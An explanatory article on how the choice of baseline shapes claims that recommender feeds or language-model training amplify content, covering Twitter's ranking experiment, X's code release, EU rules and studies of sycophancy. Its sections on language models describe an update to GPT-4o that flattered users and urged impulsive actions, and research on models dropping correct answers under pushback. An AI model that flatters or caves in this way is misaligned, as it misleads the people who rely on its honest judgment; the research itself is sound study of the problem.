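# Choosing a baseline for claims that an AI system amplifies something

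## What it means to say that a system amplifies something

In research on social media and artificial intelligence, to amplify something is to show or produce more of it than some alternative would have. People claim that video sites amplify extremist clips, that social media feeds amplify political posts, and that training amplifies chatbots' habit of agreeing with users. Wisniak and Belli (2024) observe in *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms* that the term has no agreed definition, though most people take it to mean the extra exposure that a platform's software gives to a piece of content. "Extra" implies a comparison with the exposure the content would have received under some alternative. Somebody has to choose that alternative, which is called the baseline.

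### Recommenders and feeds

A recommender is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or films, for a user. X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the steps behind its For You feed. The software looks up which accounts the user follows and what the user has recently liked, answered or shared. It then gathers recent posts from the followed accounts, plus posts from the rest of the platform that a model matches to the user's past behaviour. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by blocked accounts. For each remaining post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it, click on it or report it, and to mute or block its author. The post's score is a weighted sum of these probabilities, with negative weights for reporting, muting and blocking. The software adjusts the scores to keep one author from filling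 the page, selects the highest-scoring posts and then filters out spam and violent material.

Instagram works in much the same way. In *Baseline and Incremental*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a feed that mixes followed accounts with recommendations and scores a few hundred candidates each time in its late ranking stage. They also found that the predicted chance of a like had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the viewer's past rate of liking, which means that much of the prediction is about the viewer rather than the post. The set of items the software picks from is called the candidate pool, and a feed ordered by its predictions is called a ranked feed.

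A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023), in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, notes that people who use the term usually mean Twitter's feed before 2016, which also showed posts that those accounts had retweeted. Order matters even when two feeds contain the same posts, because few people reach the end. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

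### Language models and sycophancy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from a very large amount of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples (supervised fine-tuning). They often add reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people prefer and penalises those they do not.

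Sycophancy is a language model's excessive agreement with, or approval of, its user. People tend to like being agreed with, so a model that learns from their approval can learn to agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes one case. In April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update's training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The company's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

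*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects several descriptions of sycophancy, including a popular definition from Sharma and colleagues: answers that match the user's beliefs in preference to truthful ones. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a wider definition that requires no factual error. Under it, a response is sycophantic if affirming the user compromises independent judgment or replaces needed correction. Politeness, warmth and genuine agreement do not count on their own. Under either definition, calling agreement "excessive" requires a standard of comparison, just as "extra" does for a feed.

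### Amplification as a comparison

In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) asked legislators who were writing the word into draft laws, "Amplified relative to what?" They found people using the word in three senses. Some mean only that a platform showed the content. In this sense every post in a feed is amplified, because a feed has limited room and anything it shows takes the place of something else. Others mean that users did not ask for the content or cannot tell why it appeared, which is a complaint more about control and transparency than quantity. In the third, counterfactual sense, content is amplified when it reaches more people than it would have if the platform had worked differently. Only this sense distinguishes a system that adds to the amount of something from one that merely passes it along, so it is the sense that matters here.

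A counterfactual is what would have happened had one stated thing been different. An amplification claim compares an observed quantity, such as how often users saw hostile posts last month, with a counterfactual one, such as how often they would have seen them under the baseline. Anyone with access to the feed can count the observed quantity, but estimating the counterfactual one requires an experiment, a simulation or an assumption, because no user can go through the same month under both the system and the baseline.

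Researchers usually report the comparison in one of two ways:

*Amplification ratio* = (exposure under the system ÷ exposure under the baseline) − 1, as a percentage

*Percentage-point difference* = share under the system − share under the baseline

Exposure may be a count of views or a share of the feed, as long as both halves of the formula use the same measure. Zero means that exposure is the same under the system and the baseline. A positive value is amplification, and a negative value is deamplification. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) reports a ratio of −21.7% for left-leaning content on the first day of the test, meaning that the accounts in the study saw about a fifth less of it than under the baseline. Some researchers leave out the "minus one". On their scale, 1 means no amplification and 4 is equivalent to +300% in the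 formula above, so readers need to check which scale each study uses before comparing results.

Work on language models often measures amplification as a difference from a baseline. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) take questions in which the user holds a false belief, measure how often the trained model endorses that belief, and subtract the base model's rate. In their idealised account of training, the rate on a given question rises exactly when agreeing answers receive more reward than correcting ones, with the highest rewards weighted most heavily. The size of the rise also depends on the baseline. If the base model almost never agrees with the false belief, there are few agreeing answers to reward, and the difference stays near zero.

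The ratio and the difference can give quite different impressions of the same finding, especially when the baseline is small.

### One feed and four baselines

In this invented example, 12% of the posts in a user's ranked feed are hostile political posts. A researcher wants to know whether the recommender amplifies such posts and tries four baselines.

| Baseline | Hostile posts under the baseline | Amplification ratio | Percentage-point difference |
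|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological feed | 8% | +50% | +4 |
| Random posts from the platform | 3% | +300% | +9 |
| The platform's most popular posts | 20% | −40% | −8 |
| The user's own history | 15% | −20% | −3 |

The feed is the same in every row. A critic of the platform could correctly report that it quadruples the hostile politics people see, and the company could correctly answer that it shows them a fifth less than they choose for themselves.

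The four ratios measure different things. The ratio for the chronological row isolates the effect of choosing and ordering posts by prediction, given the accounts this person follows. Random posts represent everything people publish on the platform, most of which has nothing to do with politics. The popular posts are what a single list for all users would contain, and the user's history (the items this person has already watched, rated or liked) represents personal taste. An average of the four ratios would not measure any of these things.

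The same happens with real data. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) uses user history as the baseline. Random picks contained less sensitive content than that baseline in one dataset, but in another they amplified sensitive content more than any other method did.

### Why no baseline is neutral

Many definitions of amplification assume that one baseline shows what the feed would contain if nobody had interfered. Kristian Lum and Tomo Lazovich start from such a working definition in *The Myth of "The Algorithm"* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The definition compares the reach that "the algorithm" gives to content with the content's reach under a neutral baseline algorithm, and Lum and Lazovich go on to dispute both terms.

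"The algorithm" usually means the model that ranks the main feed. But a platform also uses hand-written business rules and models that suggest accounts to follow, order search results and flag abusive posts. All of these affect what a user sees, and much of their influence comes through the accounts the user follows. If the account suggestions have favoured a certain kind of account for years, users will follow more such accounts, and a chronological feed will be full of their posts. A researcher who compares the ranked feed with the chronological one will detect only what the ranking model adds, because the comparison subtracts the earlier favouritism as part of the baseline.

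Lum and Lazovich built a small simulation to show how large this error can be. It contains 100 accounts whose interests all come from the same distribution. The ranking places the most relevant posts at the top, except that a few arbitrarily chosen accounts get an undeserved boost. Users have a 5% chance of following each account they are shown. After 50 rounds, the researchers divide the favoured accounts' appearances in the ranked feed by their appearances in a chronological feed. If the boost has been the same throughout, this method finds no amplification, however large the boost, because the follow lists already contain the same bias. If there was no boost in the past, it finds that a strongly boosted group gets about four times the exposure. If the boost was strong in the past and is weaker now, the favoured accounts appear to be deamplified. The simulation shows that a measurement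 of zero amplification can hide a large advantage, but it can't indicate the size of the error on any actual platform, because real people do not follow accounts at random and do not all share the same interests.

A chronological feed has biases even without that history. Reverse chronological order is itself a simple algorithm, as Narayanan points out, and it continues to benefit accounts that already have a wide reach. Stray and colleagues add that it rewards whoever posts most often and has no defence against spam. A chronological feed is hardly a realistic alternative on a service such as YouTube or Spotify, where a list of every new item would be useless.

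Popularity rankings favour items that do well early. *Good Question!* (2026) recounts the Music Lab experiments of Salganik and colleagues, in which small initial differences between songs grew into vast inequalities in downloads once listeners could see what others had chosen. In a later experiment by Muchnik and colleagues, a single positive vote on a social news site raised an item's final rating by 25%. A list of the most popular posts therefore partly reflects which posts got the first few votes, yet researchers sometimes call such a list neutral. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) uses a ranking with personalisation and engagement rewards switched off as its "neutral baseline". This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of those two settings, but the baseline is still a popularity ranking.

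Random selection depends on the candidate pool, even though it looks like the safest baseline because it ignores everything about a post. Bower, Lum and colleagues (2022), in *Random Isn't Always Fair*, studied recommenders that first gather candidates with little computation and then order them. When the gathering step produced an unbalanced pool, shuffling the candidates could spread exposure less equally than ranking them by relevance did. User history has a similar weakness as a baseline, because people can only watch or like what some feed, search result or friend has shown them.

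For language models, the base model seems a natural baseline because it comes before any training on human approval, but this choice too partly determines the result. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from base model to final release. Every base model shifted towards a wrong answer when told that someone had claimed it was right, and a professor's claim shifted them more than an unreliable person's. The tendency to drop a correct answer when the user objects was largely absent from the base models but present in every post-trained version. A study that uses the base model as its baseline will therefore detect most of the caving in to objections but subtract the deference already present after pre-training. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, which is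 small by current standards, so the pattern may not carry over to the largest chatbots.

A chronological baseline is useful for finding out what ranking adds on a platform as it stands today, but not for finding out whether the platform as a whole has favoured someone over the years. Researchers should therefore choose a baseline that fits their question and name it in their claim. For some concerns, Lum and Lazovich would use no baseline. If any exposure to a kind of content is harmful, they suggest counting how many people see it, whether or not another design would have shown them less. If the concern is that some groups get an unfair share of attention, they would measure how unequally the platform distributes exposure, along with how satisfied readers are with what they get.

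## Turning the claim into a comparison that can be tested

A claim such as "TikTok amplifies self-harm videos" is too vague to test. Before choosing a baseline, a researcher should specify what supposedly increases, for which users, in which of TikTok's feeds, over what period, and which part of the system would be different in the comparison. Usually only one or two baselines will then fit.

### Writing the specification

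"What increases" covers both the content and the measure. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, point out that the amount of "fake news" varies greatly with the definition, so a study should state how it identified the content. It should also report the labellers' instructions and how often they agreed or, if software did the labelling, its training data and error rates. The article recommends measuring impressions (the number of times users saw an item) rather than likes and shares, which depend more on the users than on the recommender. Impressions can still be disputed as a measure. In their earlier article on amplification in court, Stray and colleagues ask what a judge should do with an item that reached no more people than under the baseline but appeared higher on the page, or more often.

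An average over all users can hide what happens to one group. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* reports that X's For You feed showed left-leaning accounts over 22% more right-leaning content than their chronological feeds did, and showed right-leaning accounts 17% less left-leaning content. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) offer a template that can be used to name the group. They wrote it for audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. Each scenario names an affected party, its relevant characteristics, the harm, the platform's involvement and the wider effect on society. In their example, the recommender behind TikTok's For You feed overexposes a young adult in a personal crisis to videos that describe or show self-harm.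 The example specifies the user and the feed but gives no baseline for "overexposes", and the template does not include a time period.

The length of a test matters because users and publishers adapt. Users in some experiments took three to six months to adjust to a new recommender, according to Stray and colleagues. When Facebook reduced the visibility of sensational posts about health and politics, some publishers posted more sensational stories about crime. A one-week test and a one-year test can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

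The choice of which part to change does the most to determine the baseline. For hostile political posts in a ranked feed, the options include:

- **Ordering:** the same candidate posts, shuffled or sorted by time.
- **Candidate pool:** the same ranking model, choosing only among posts from followed accounts.
- **Moderation:** the same pool and ranking, with different rules for removing or demoting posts.
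- **The whole product:** a world without the platform, which Lum and Lazovich mention as the broadest possible baseline.

A comparison can easily change two of these at once by accident. X's For You feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, while its chronological Following feed does not. The AI-agent audit found 14.2% more political content in For You than in Following, but that figure combines the effects of a wider candidate pool and a different ordering.

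In 2016, Facebook added emoji reactions, including an angry face, to the like button, and its ranking formula came to count a reaction five times as much as a like. The right baseline for the claim that this amplified angry posts depends on which change the claim is about. The baseline is a feed that counts the same reactions equally with likes if the claim is about the weight, or a Facebook with only a like button if it is about the reactions themselves. Facebook eventually reversed the weighting, and Meßmer and Degeling report that users then received less problematic content. Because the reaction buttons stayed, this is evidence about the effect of the weight.

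Sometimes the imagined change is much larger than the claim suggests. In *Susan Wojcicki Wants You To Think That YouTube's Algorithm is All-Powerful*, the political scientist Kevin Munger discusses Caleb, a young man who became a far-right radical after YouTube recommended him a video by a popular creator. Munger asks how different the recommender would have had to be to prevent this, and doubts that any recommendation system, human or automated, would have kept such a popular creator from Caleb entirely. A researcher could still ask whether YouTube showed Caleb more such videos than another design would have, but that would test a claim about his exposure, not about what made him a radical.

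A version of the TikTok claim that could be tested and shown to be false might read: "Over their first 30 days, new accounts that behave like young adults in a personal crisis see a larger share of self-harm videos in the For You feed than they would with personalisation turned off."

### Matching the baseline to the question

Each question below needs a different baseline, and some baselines are much harder to obtain than others. A test account is one that researchers run to record what a platform shows it.

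| Question | Baseline | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Did ranking cause this? | The same system and candidate posts, without ranking | An experiment inside the platform; test accounts can approximate it where the platform offers an unranked feed |
| Did the latest update cause this? | The previous version of the system | An experiment inside the platform, or records from before and after the update |
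| Does it exceed what the user wants? | The user's preferences | User histories, data that users donate, or a survey |
| Does the model exaggerate its data? | The matching part of the training data | The training data, with labels for the trait in question |
| Did post-training add this? | The base model | A base model that the developer has released, or access inside the company |
| Is it more flattering than people are? | Human answers to the same questions | The model's answers and a collection of human ones |
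| Does the user's opinion change the answer? | The same question without the opinion | Ordinary use of the model |

Audits have found that accounts which blindly follow recommendations end up with increasingly partisan, conspiratorial or false content, while studies of real users suggest that recommenders are not the main source of attention to extreme content. In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) used a simulation to show that both can be true. Their simulated users rarely chose niche content even when it was recommended, because they got little out of it, and the recommender could then deamplify it. The audits measured where recommendations lead a user with no preferences, which is a poor guide to whether a system amplifies content beyond what actual users want.

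Answering questions about a recommender also requires an assumption about how users behave. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in what a platform distributes under one algorithm compared with another, holding user behaviour constant. In practice, users change their behaviour in response to what they see. Researchers can randomly assign users to two versions of a feed, or make test accounts follow a fixed rule, such as always clicking the third recommended video. A fixed rule removes users' reactions from the comparison, but the result then applies to accounts that follow the rule, and few people behave that way.

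Researchers can be tempted to replace their question with one that their access lets them answer. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* needed no platform's cooperation, because it ran standard recommenders on existing data about films and fan fiction and compared their output with users' histories. This is a sound way to compare those recommenders with one another, but it can't establish what a commercial platform does. The ranking question requires access that outsiders rarely have. They see the posts that a platform served but almost never the candidates it passed over, so they cannot reorder the same pool. They usually compare the ranked feed with whatever alternative the platform offers, and they should then say that the candidate pool may also differ.

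### The dispute over the word in law and policy

Legislators have put "amplification" into laws and bills without settling these details. A law would cover different things under each of the three senses that Stray and colleagues distinguished. Daphne Keller's *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021) uses a fourth definition, broader than the counterfactual one, which covers platform features that expose people to content beyond what basic hosting or transmission would.

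| Meaning | Where it appears | What it would count |
|---|---|---|
| More reach than under a stated alternative | Twitter's 2021 experiment on politicians' posts | Only content that gained reach relative to that alternative |
| Distribution | The US Justice Against Malicious Algorithms bill, which refers to enhancing the prominence of some information over other information | Nearly everything in a personalised feed |
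| Lack of user control or understanding | The US Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms bill | Content that the platform selected in a way users cannot readily understand, unless they searched for it |
| Exposure beyond basic hosting or transmission | Keller's essay | Recommendations, ranked feeds, search results and posts that spread through users' own sharing |

If a ranked feed shows a user fewer hostile political posts than a chronological feed would, it deamplifies those posts relative to the chronological baseline. Under the distribution sense, the platform still amplifies every hostile post it shows. It probably does so under the control sense too, unless the user can see why each post appeared. Keller's definition also covers a ranked feed. When people forward an election rumour to one another on WhatsApp, Keller explicitly includes this kind of spread, but a comparison between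 two recommenders would miss it because no recommender chose the message.

The baseline in Keller's definition is a platform that only stores and transmits content. Such a platform is hard to measure because YouTube without search or recommendations would be a different service, and its users would find videos in ways that current data do not record. Keller accepts that the concept is fuzzy at the edges and relies on a rough conventional meaning. That is enough for her essay, which is about whether governments may regulate reach at all, but it is too imprecise to support a claim that a system amplifies something by a given percentage.

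The two American bills have a similar problem. The Dangerous Algorithms bill exempts feeds that a platform sorts by time, alphabetically, at random, by user rating or by number of views. Lum and Lazovich read these exemptions as a hint about which baselines the drafters might consider neutral. But the exemptions are for designs that users can understand, and such designs can still heavily favour some posts, as a list of the most viewed posts does. The Malicious Algorithms bill would make platforms liable for amplification that relies on "information specific to an individual". Stray and colleagues observe that even a chronological feed fits this description, because it uses the list of accounts the person follows.

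Stray and colleagues argue that under a broad definition, in which amplifying content means distributing it, a ban on amplifying some kind of content would amount to a ban on the content itself. Keller reaches a related conclusion from American case law, in which courts examine laws that burden speech as strictly as laws that forbid it. Stray and colleagues would replace the word "amplification" with plainer statements, such as the percentage by which an item's reach under one named system exceeds its reach under another. The specification already contains most of the information needed for that statement.

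Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to analyse how the "amplification and potentially rapid and wide dissemination" of illegal content, and of content that breaks their own terms, influences the risks they create. The article does not specify a baseline. Liberties and EPD, two European civil society groups, reviewed platforms' risk assessments and found no baseline metrics, amplification rates or counterfactual analysis.

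### What Article 38 requires

The DSA does provide a baseline that researchers can use. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one option for each recommender that is "not based on profiling". The DSA uses the definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as their interests or behaviour. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) summarises the duty, roughly, as offering a non-personalised version of the recommender.

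That wording doesn't require a chronological feed. A platform could show everyone the same popular videos, as TikTok chose to do. Moncrieff (2023), in *Our compliance with the Digital Services Act*, explains that European users who turn personalisation off get locally and globally popular videos in For You, while their Following and Friends feeds become chronological. One setting therefore produces two baselines within the same app. In the invented example earlier, a chronological baseline gave a ratio of +50% and a popularity baseline gave −40% for the same feed, so a study that describes its baseline only as "the non-profiled option" omits information essential to interpreting its result.

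News coverage often blurs the difference between a chronological feed and a non-profiled one. In October 2025 a Dutch court ruled for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom against Meta, whose apps kept returning users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another. The court ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice of a "chronological or otherwise non-profiling-based" system, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal described it in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), which upheld the order in March 2026. Reuters' *Dutch court upholds ruling forcing Meta to offer chronological feeds* (2026) mentions only the chronological option. Meta has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, according to Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* (2026). As of July 2026, the European Commission had issued no official interpretation of Article 27(3), the related rule on letting users choose between recommenders.

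The Dutch case matters to researchers because if an app silently restores the profiled feed when it reopens, a test account meant to record the baseline will record the system under study instead. Meta changed this for Dutch users in January 2026, so researchers elsewhere in the EU should check the setting in every session. Bits of Freedom also complained that the non-profiled version lacked important functions. The appeal court did not rule on this because the group had attached no claim to it, but missing functions could change how people use the app and therefore what they see.

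Switching one account between the profiled and non-profiled feeds creates another problem. In its guidelines, the European Data Protection Board advises platforms to stop collecting data for profiling while the non-profiled option is on (EDPB, 2025). An account that returns to the profiled feed after a month would then have a gap in its history, so its feed might differ from an uninterrupted account's. Using separate, matched accounts avoids this.

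Official audits give little information about what the non-profiled option contains. According to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), Meta's auditors at EY reported that Facebook and Instagram users could reach the choice of recommender directly and easily. The Dutch court found this untrue of several sections of both apps. EDRi (2026), a European network of digital rights groups, has filed a similar complaint about YouTube. These disputes are about how users reach the option, but a researcher needs to know how the platform selects and orders posts once a user has chosen it.

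### Why published code does not supply a baseline

With the full code, models and data, a researcher could in principle build any baseline by rerunning the recommender with one part changed. X has come closer to allowing this than most platforms. It published much of its recommender in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated release, which runs to about 615,000 lines of code. Such audits are rare, and Bekavac and Mayer cite a review of 176 algorithm audits in which only one had inspected source code, and not that of a recommender.

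Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They started from the code that assembles the For You feed and traced each decision to the components and data behind it, setting aside code that the feed never calls. On the live serving path, meaning the code that the release uses to build the feed, they found 13 places where the software depends on something the release does not contain. The gaps affect every stage that a rerun would need:

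- **Candidates.** The software gathers some 1,700 posts for each feed. About 35 sources supply posts from accounts the user does not follow, but undisclosed settings determine which sources run and how much each contributes.
- **Predictions.** A model called Navi predicts 15 kinds of engagement with each post. The release contains the code that calls Navi but not the model.
- **Weights.** All 30 published weights for combining the predictions are set to zero. With these defaults every post would have a base score of zero, so the code could not reproduce the ranking.
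- **Labels.** X's language model, Grok, can mark posts as spam, violent or low quality. The filters that use some of these labels are public, but the prompts and the model that produce them are not.

Releasing Grok's prompts and model would only partly close the last gap, because a researcher who ran Grok again on a post might get different labels from the one set X stores for it. An exact rerun would also need the stored labels.

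X's published code can only partly support a claim that X amplifies posts by paying users. In the 2023 release, posts by authors with a paid blue checkmark had their scores multiplied by four for followers and by two for everyone else. By 2025 those multipliers were gone or remained only in code that no longer runs. The author's checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, but the release does not show whether it raises or lowers a post's score, or by how much. It would therefore be wrong to report the old multipliers as current, and a guess to conclude from their absence that X no longer favours paying users. Leftover code elsewhere in the release could mislead in the same way, since it refers to 36 settings that the release no longer defines.

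In their audit, Bekavac and Mayer could not observe which parts of the code X actually runs or with what settings, and they did not examine the rewritten version that X published in January 2026. Their finding of 13 gaps therefore covers only the 2025 release.

Even so, incomplete code can help a researcher ask for the right data. The DSA lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms, and it neither mentions nor excludes source code. Bekavac and Mayer suggest requesting, among other items, the ranking model's scores for matched posts with the checkmark input switched on and off. Comparing these scores would show how much the checkmark changes a post's score, but working out how many more people see the post would also require the competing candidate posts and the rest of the pipeline.

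## Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological feed

The most common baseline in studies of amplification on social media is a chronological feed. The method comes from an experiment at Twitter, which kept a random 1% of its users on the old chronological feed when it began ranking the home feed in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena et al., 2021) compared this control group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a sample of 4% of the other users, who got ranked feeds unless they opted out.

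### Reach in Twitter's experiment

Huszár and colleagues measured reach, the number of users who saw at least one tweet from a given set in a given period, such as a day. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the user's screen for at least half a second. Their amplification ratio compares reach in the ranked group with reach in the control group, after adjusting for the groups' sizes.

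The study covered 3,634 accounts belonging to national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. Every party had a positive ratio, and some exceeded +200%, meaning they reached more than three times as many people. In six of the seven countries, the largest mainstream party of the right had a higher ratio than the largest mainstream party of the left. The gap was especially large in Canada (Conservatives +167%, Liberals +43%) and the United Kingdom (Conservatives +176%, Labour +112%). In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Leaving out top government officials did not change the pattern.

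Parties of the far left and far right, such as Vox in Spain and the AfD in Germany, generally had lower ratios than moderate parties in the same country. This is evidence against the common belief that Twitter's ranking favoured political extremes, but it only covers elected politicians. Extremists outside parliament may have fared differently.

The results for American news depended on whose ratings were used to label the outlets. Under AllSides' media bias ratings, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. Under ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which grades some left-leaning publications as more neutral than AllSides does, the partisan left had a notably low ratio of 10.5%, and most of the other categories were close to one another.

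Every party's ratio could be positive even if ranking did not favour politics. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, cite experiments at Twitter in which the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform, and people who scroll for longer see more tweets of every kind. Ranked feeds also included some tweets from accounts the user did not follow, so a party could reach people whose chronological feeds would never have contained its tweets. Both effects can raise the reach of almost anything, so the differences between parties are more informative than the size of any one ratio.

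Random assignment did not fully separate the two groups, because people in the control group still saw what users with ranked feeds retweeted. Huszár and colleagues expect this to have made the groups more alike, so their ratios probably understate the effect of ranking.

### Party groups and individual politicians

When Huszár and colleagues analyzed politicians individually, they no longer found a gap between left and right. There was no statistically significant association between a politician's ratio and party. Some politicians had ratios of up to +400%, while others reached fewer people on ranked feeds than on chronological ones.

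The two results are compatible because a party's reach is not the sum of its members' reach. Someone who sees tweets from five Conservative politicians counts five times in the individual figures but only once in the party's. The party ratio therefore depends on how far the politicians' audiences overlap, as this invented example of two parties with two politicians each shows:

| | Party A | Party B |
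|---|---|---|
| Reach of each politician, chronological | 100 | 100 |
| Reach of each politician, ranked | 200 | 200 |
| Ratio for each politician | +100% | +100% |
| Reach of the party, chronological | 100 (both have the same audience) | 200 (separate audiences) |
| Reach of the party, ranked | 400 (separate audiences) | 400 (separate audiences) |
| Ratio for the party | +300% | +100% |

All four politicians gain equally, but Party A's ratio is three times Party B's because ranking brought Party A's tweets to people outside a single shared circle of followers. Audience size also affects the party ratio, since a party's most widely read members account for most of its combined reach, whereas a comparison of individuals gives an obscure backbencher the same weight as a party leader.

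The experiment therefore supports the claim that ranking widened the audience of right-wing parties more than that of left-wing ones. It doesn't support the claim that a typical right-wing politician got a bigger boost than a typical left-wing one, but it doesn't rule this out either, because individual ratios varied so much that the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

### A third feed built from users' ratings

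A chronological baseline accounts for which accounts people follow, but not for which posts from those accounts they want to see. If someone follows a columnist and prefers the angry columns, a ranked feed that picks out those columns will amplify anger relative to the chronological feed, while showing the reader what they would have chosen. Milli and colleagues added a third feed to test whether users' preferences explain such amplification.

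In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets of each person's ranked feed while the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. An overlay kept participants from reading the ranked feed early. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds, mixed in random order. They judged the emotions each author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, whether a political tweet attacked the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

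Milli and colleagues reported differences in standard deviations of the scores in the chronological feed, a measure of how widely those scores vary. Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisan and more hostile to political opponents (by 0.24 each). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. After reading tweets from the ranked feed, people felt worse about the other political side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the participants, labelled the tweets.

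The participants wanted tweets like those in the ranked feed only slightly more than those in the chronological feed (0.06), and they wanted the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's (−0.18). At least for politics, then, the ranking did not simply select the posts people would have chosen themselves.

Milli and colleagues then built the third feed from the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated. They gave a tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person didn't want more, and kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But it was less partisan mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side, and less hostile mainly because it had fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as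 in Twitter's feed.

Using the third feed as the baseline therefore changes what the ranking appears to amplify. Compared with that feed, Twitter's ranking amplified hostile political tweets, but it also amplified tweets from the reader's political opponents, which many people would consider a benefit. A variant that broke ties between equally rated tweets by favoring the less hostile one showed much less hostile content without showing more from the reader's own side, so the trade-off may be avoidable.

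The third feed could draw on only about 20 tweets, half of which the ranking had selected. If civil posts from the other side were rare among them, participants had little chance to ask for more. The sample was younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users overall. The study compared short-term reactions to particular tweets, which may not accumulate into lasting changes in attitude.

### AI-run accounts on X

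*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) made the same comparison on X without real users. The researchers wrote 14 personas based on US census data and the Pew Research Center's typology of American voters. They planned 80 accounts per persona, 1,120 in total, but many failed verification at sign-up and 826 ran. From 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the presidential election, each account was scheduled to visit both the For You feed and the chronological Following feed four times a day, for about ten minutes per visit. OpenAI's GPT-4o processed every post and selected a response based on the account's persona: like it, follow its author, open the replies or ignore it.

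The table gives amplification ratios for the For You feed relative to the Following feed. An asterisk marks an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

| Content | Share of Following feed | All accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
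| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

A post is "polarising" here if it sets social groups against each other in a moral conflict. The whole increase in toxic posts came from left-leaning accounts, and the near-zero figure for widely followed authors combines a clear fall for one side with a clear rise for the other. Right-leaning posts gained about equally on both sides. Personalisation doesn't easily explain this, because a feed that catered to each user's politics would have shown left-leaning accounts fewer right-leaning posts.

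The 826 accounts behind these figures were less varied than their number suggests. All accounts with the same persona ran on the same prompt, so the comparison between left and right is effectively between eight personas and six. The researchers allowed for this when they calculated their margins of error. GPT-4o also made every choice for the accounts, so any tendency in its choices would have affected what X learned about them.

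X also partly shaped the chronological baseline. Before the test began, each account's follows came from X's page of suggested accounts, and the agents followed only 13 more authors in about 243,000 recorded actions. The comparison would therefore have missed any lean in X's suggestions.

The ratio for left-leaning posts was −21.7% on the first day, as mentioned earlier, so someone auditing only that day would have concluded that X suppresses the left. The ratio was −6.2% over the first week, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero, and −6.1% over the whole test. The ratio for polarising posts fell from +48.4% on the first day to +32.8% over the first week, and the ratio for widely followed authors fell from +14.5% to +3.3%.

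The researchers think the algorithm was adjusting to new users. They also considered whether activity on one feed had altered the other. This would have made the feeds more alike and pulled the ratios towards zero. They argue against it because the estimates stopped changing after a week. That argument is weaker than it looks, because each estimate averages everything since day one, so it moves slowly even when the daily figures are still changing. Spillover in the first few days would also have produced the early drop. Separate estimates for each week, or accounts that only ever visited one feed, would settle the question better.

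### The influence of followed accounts

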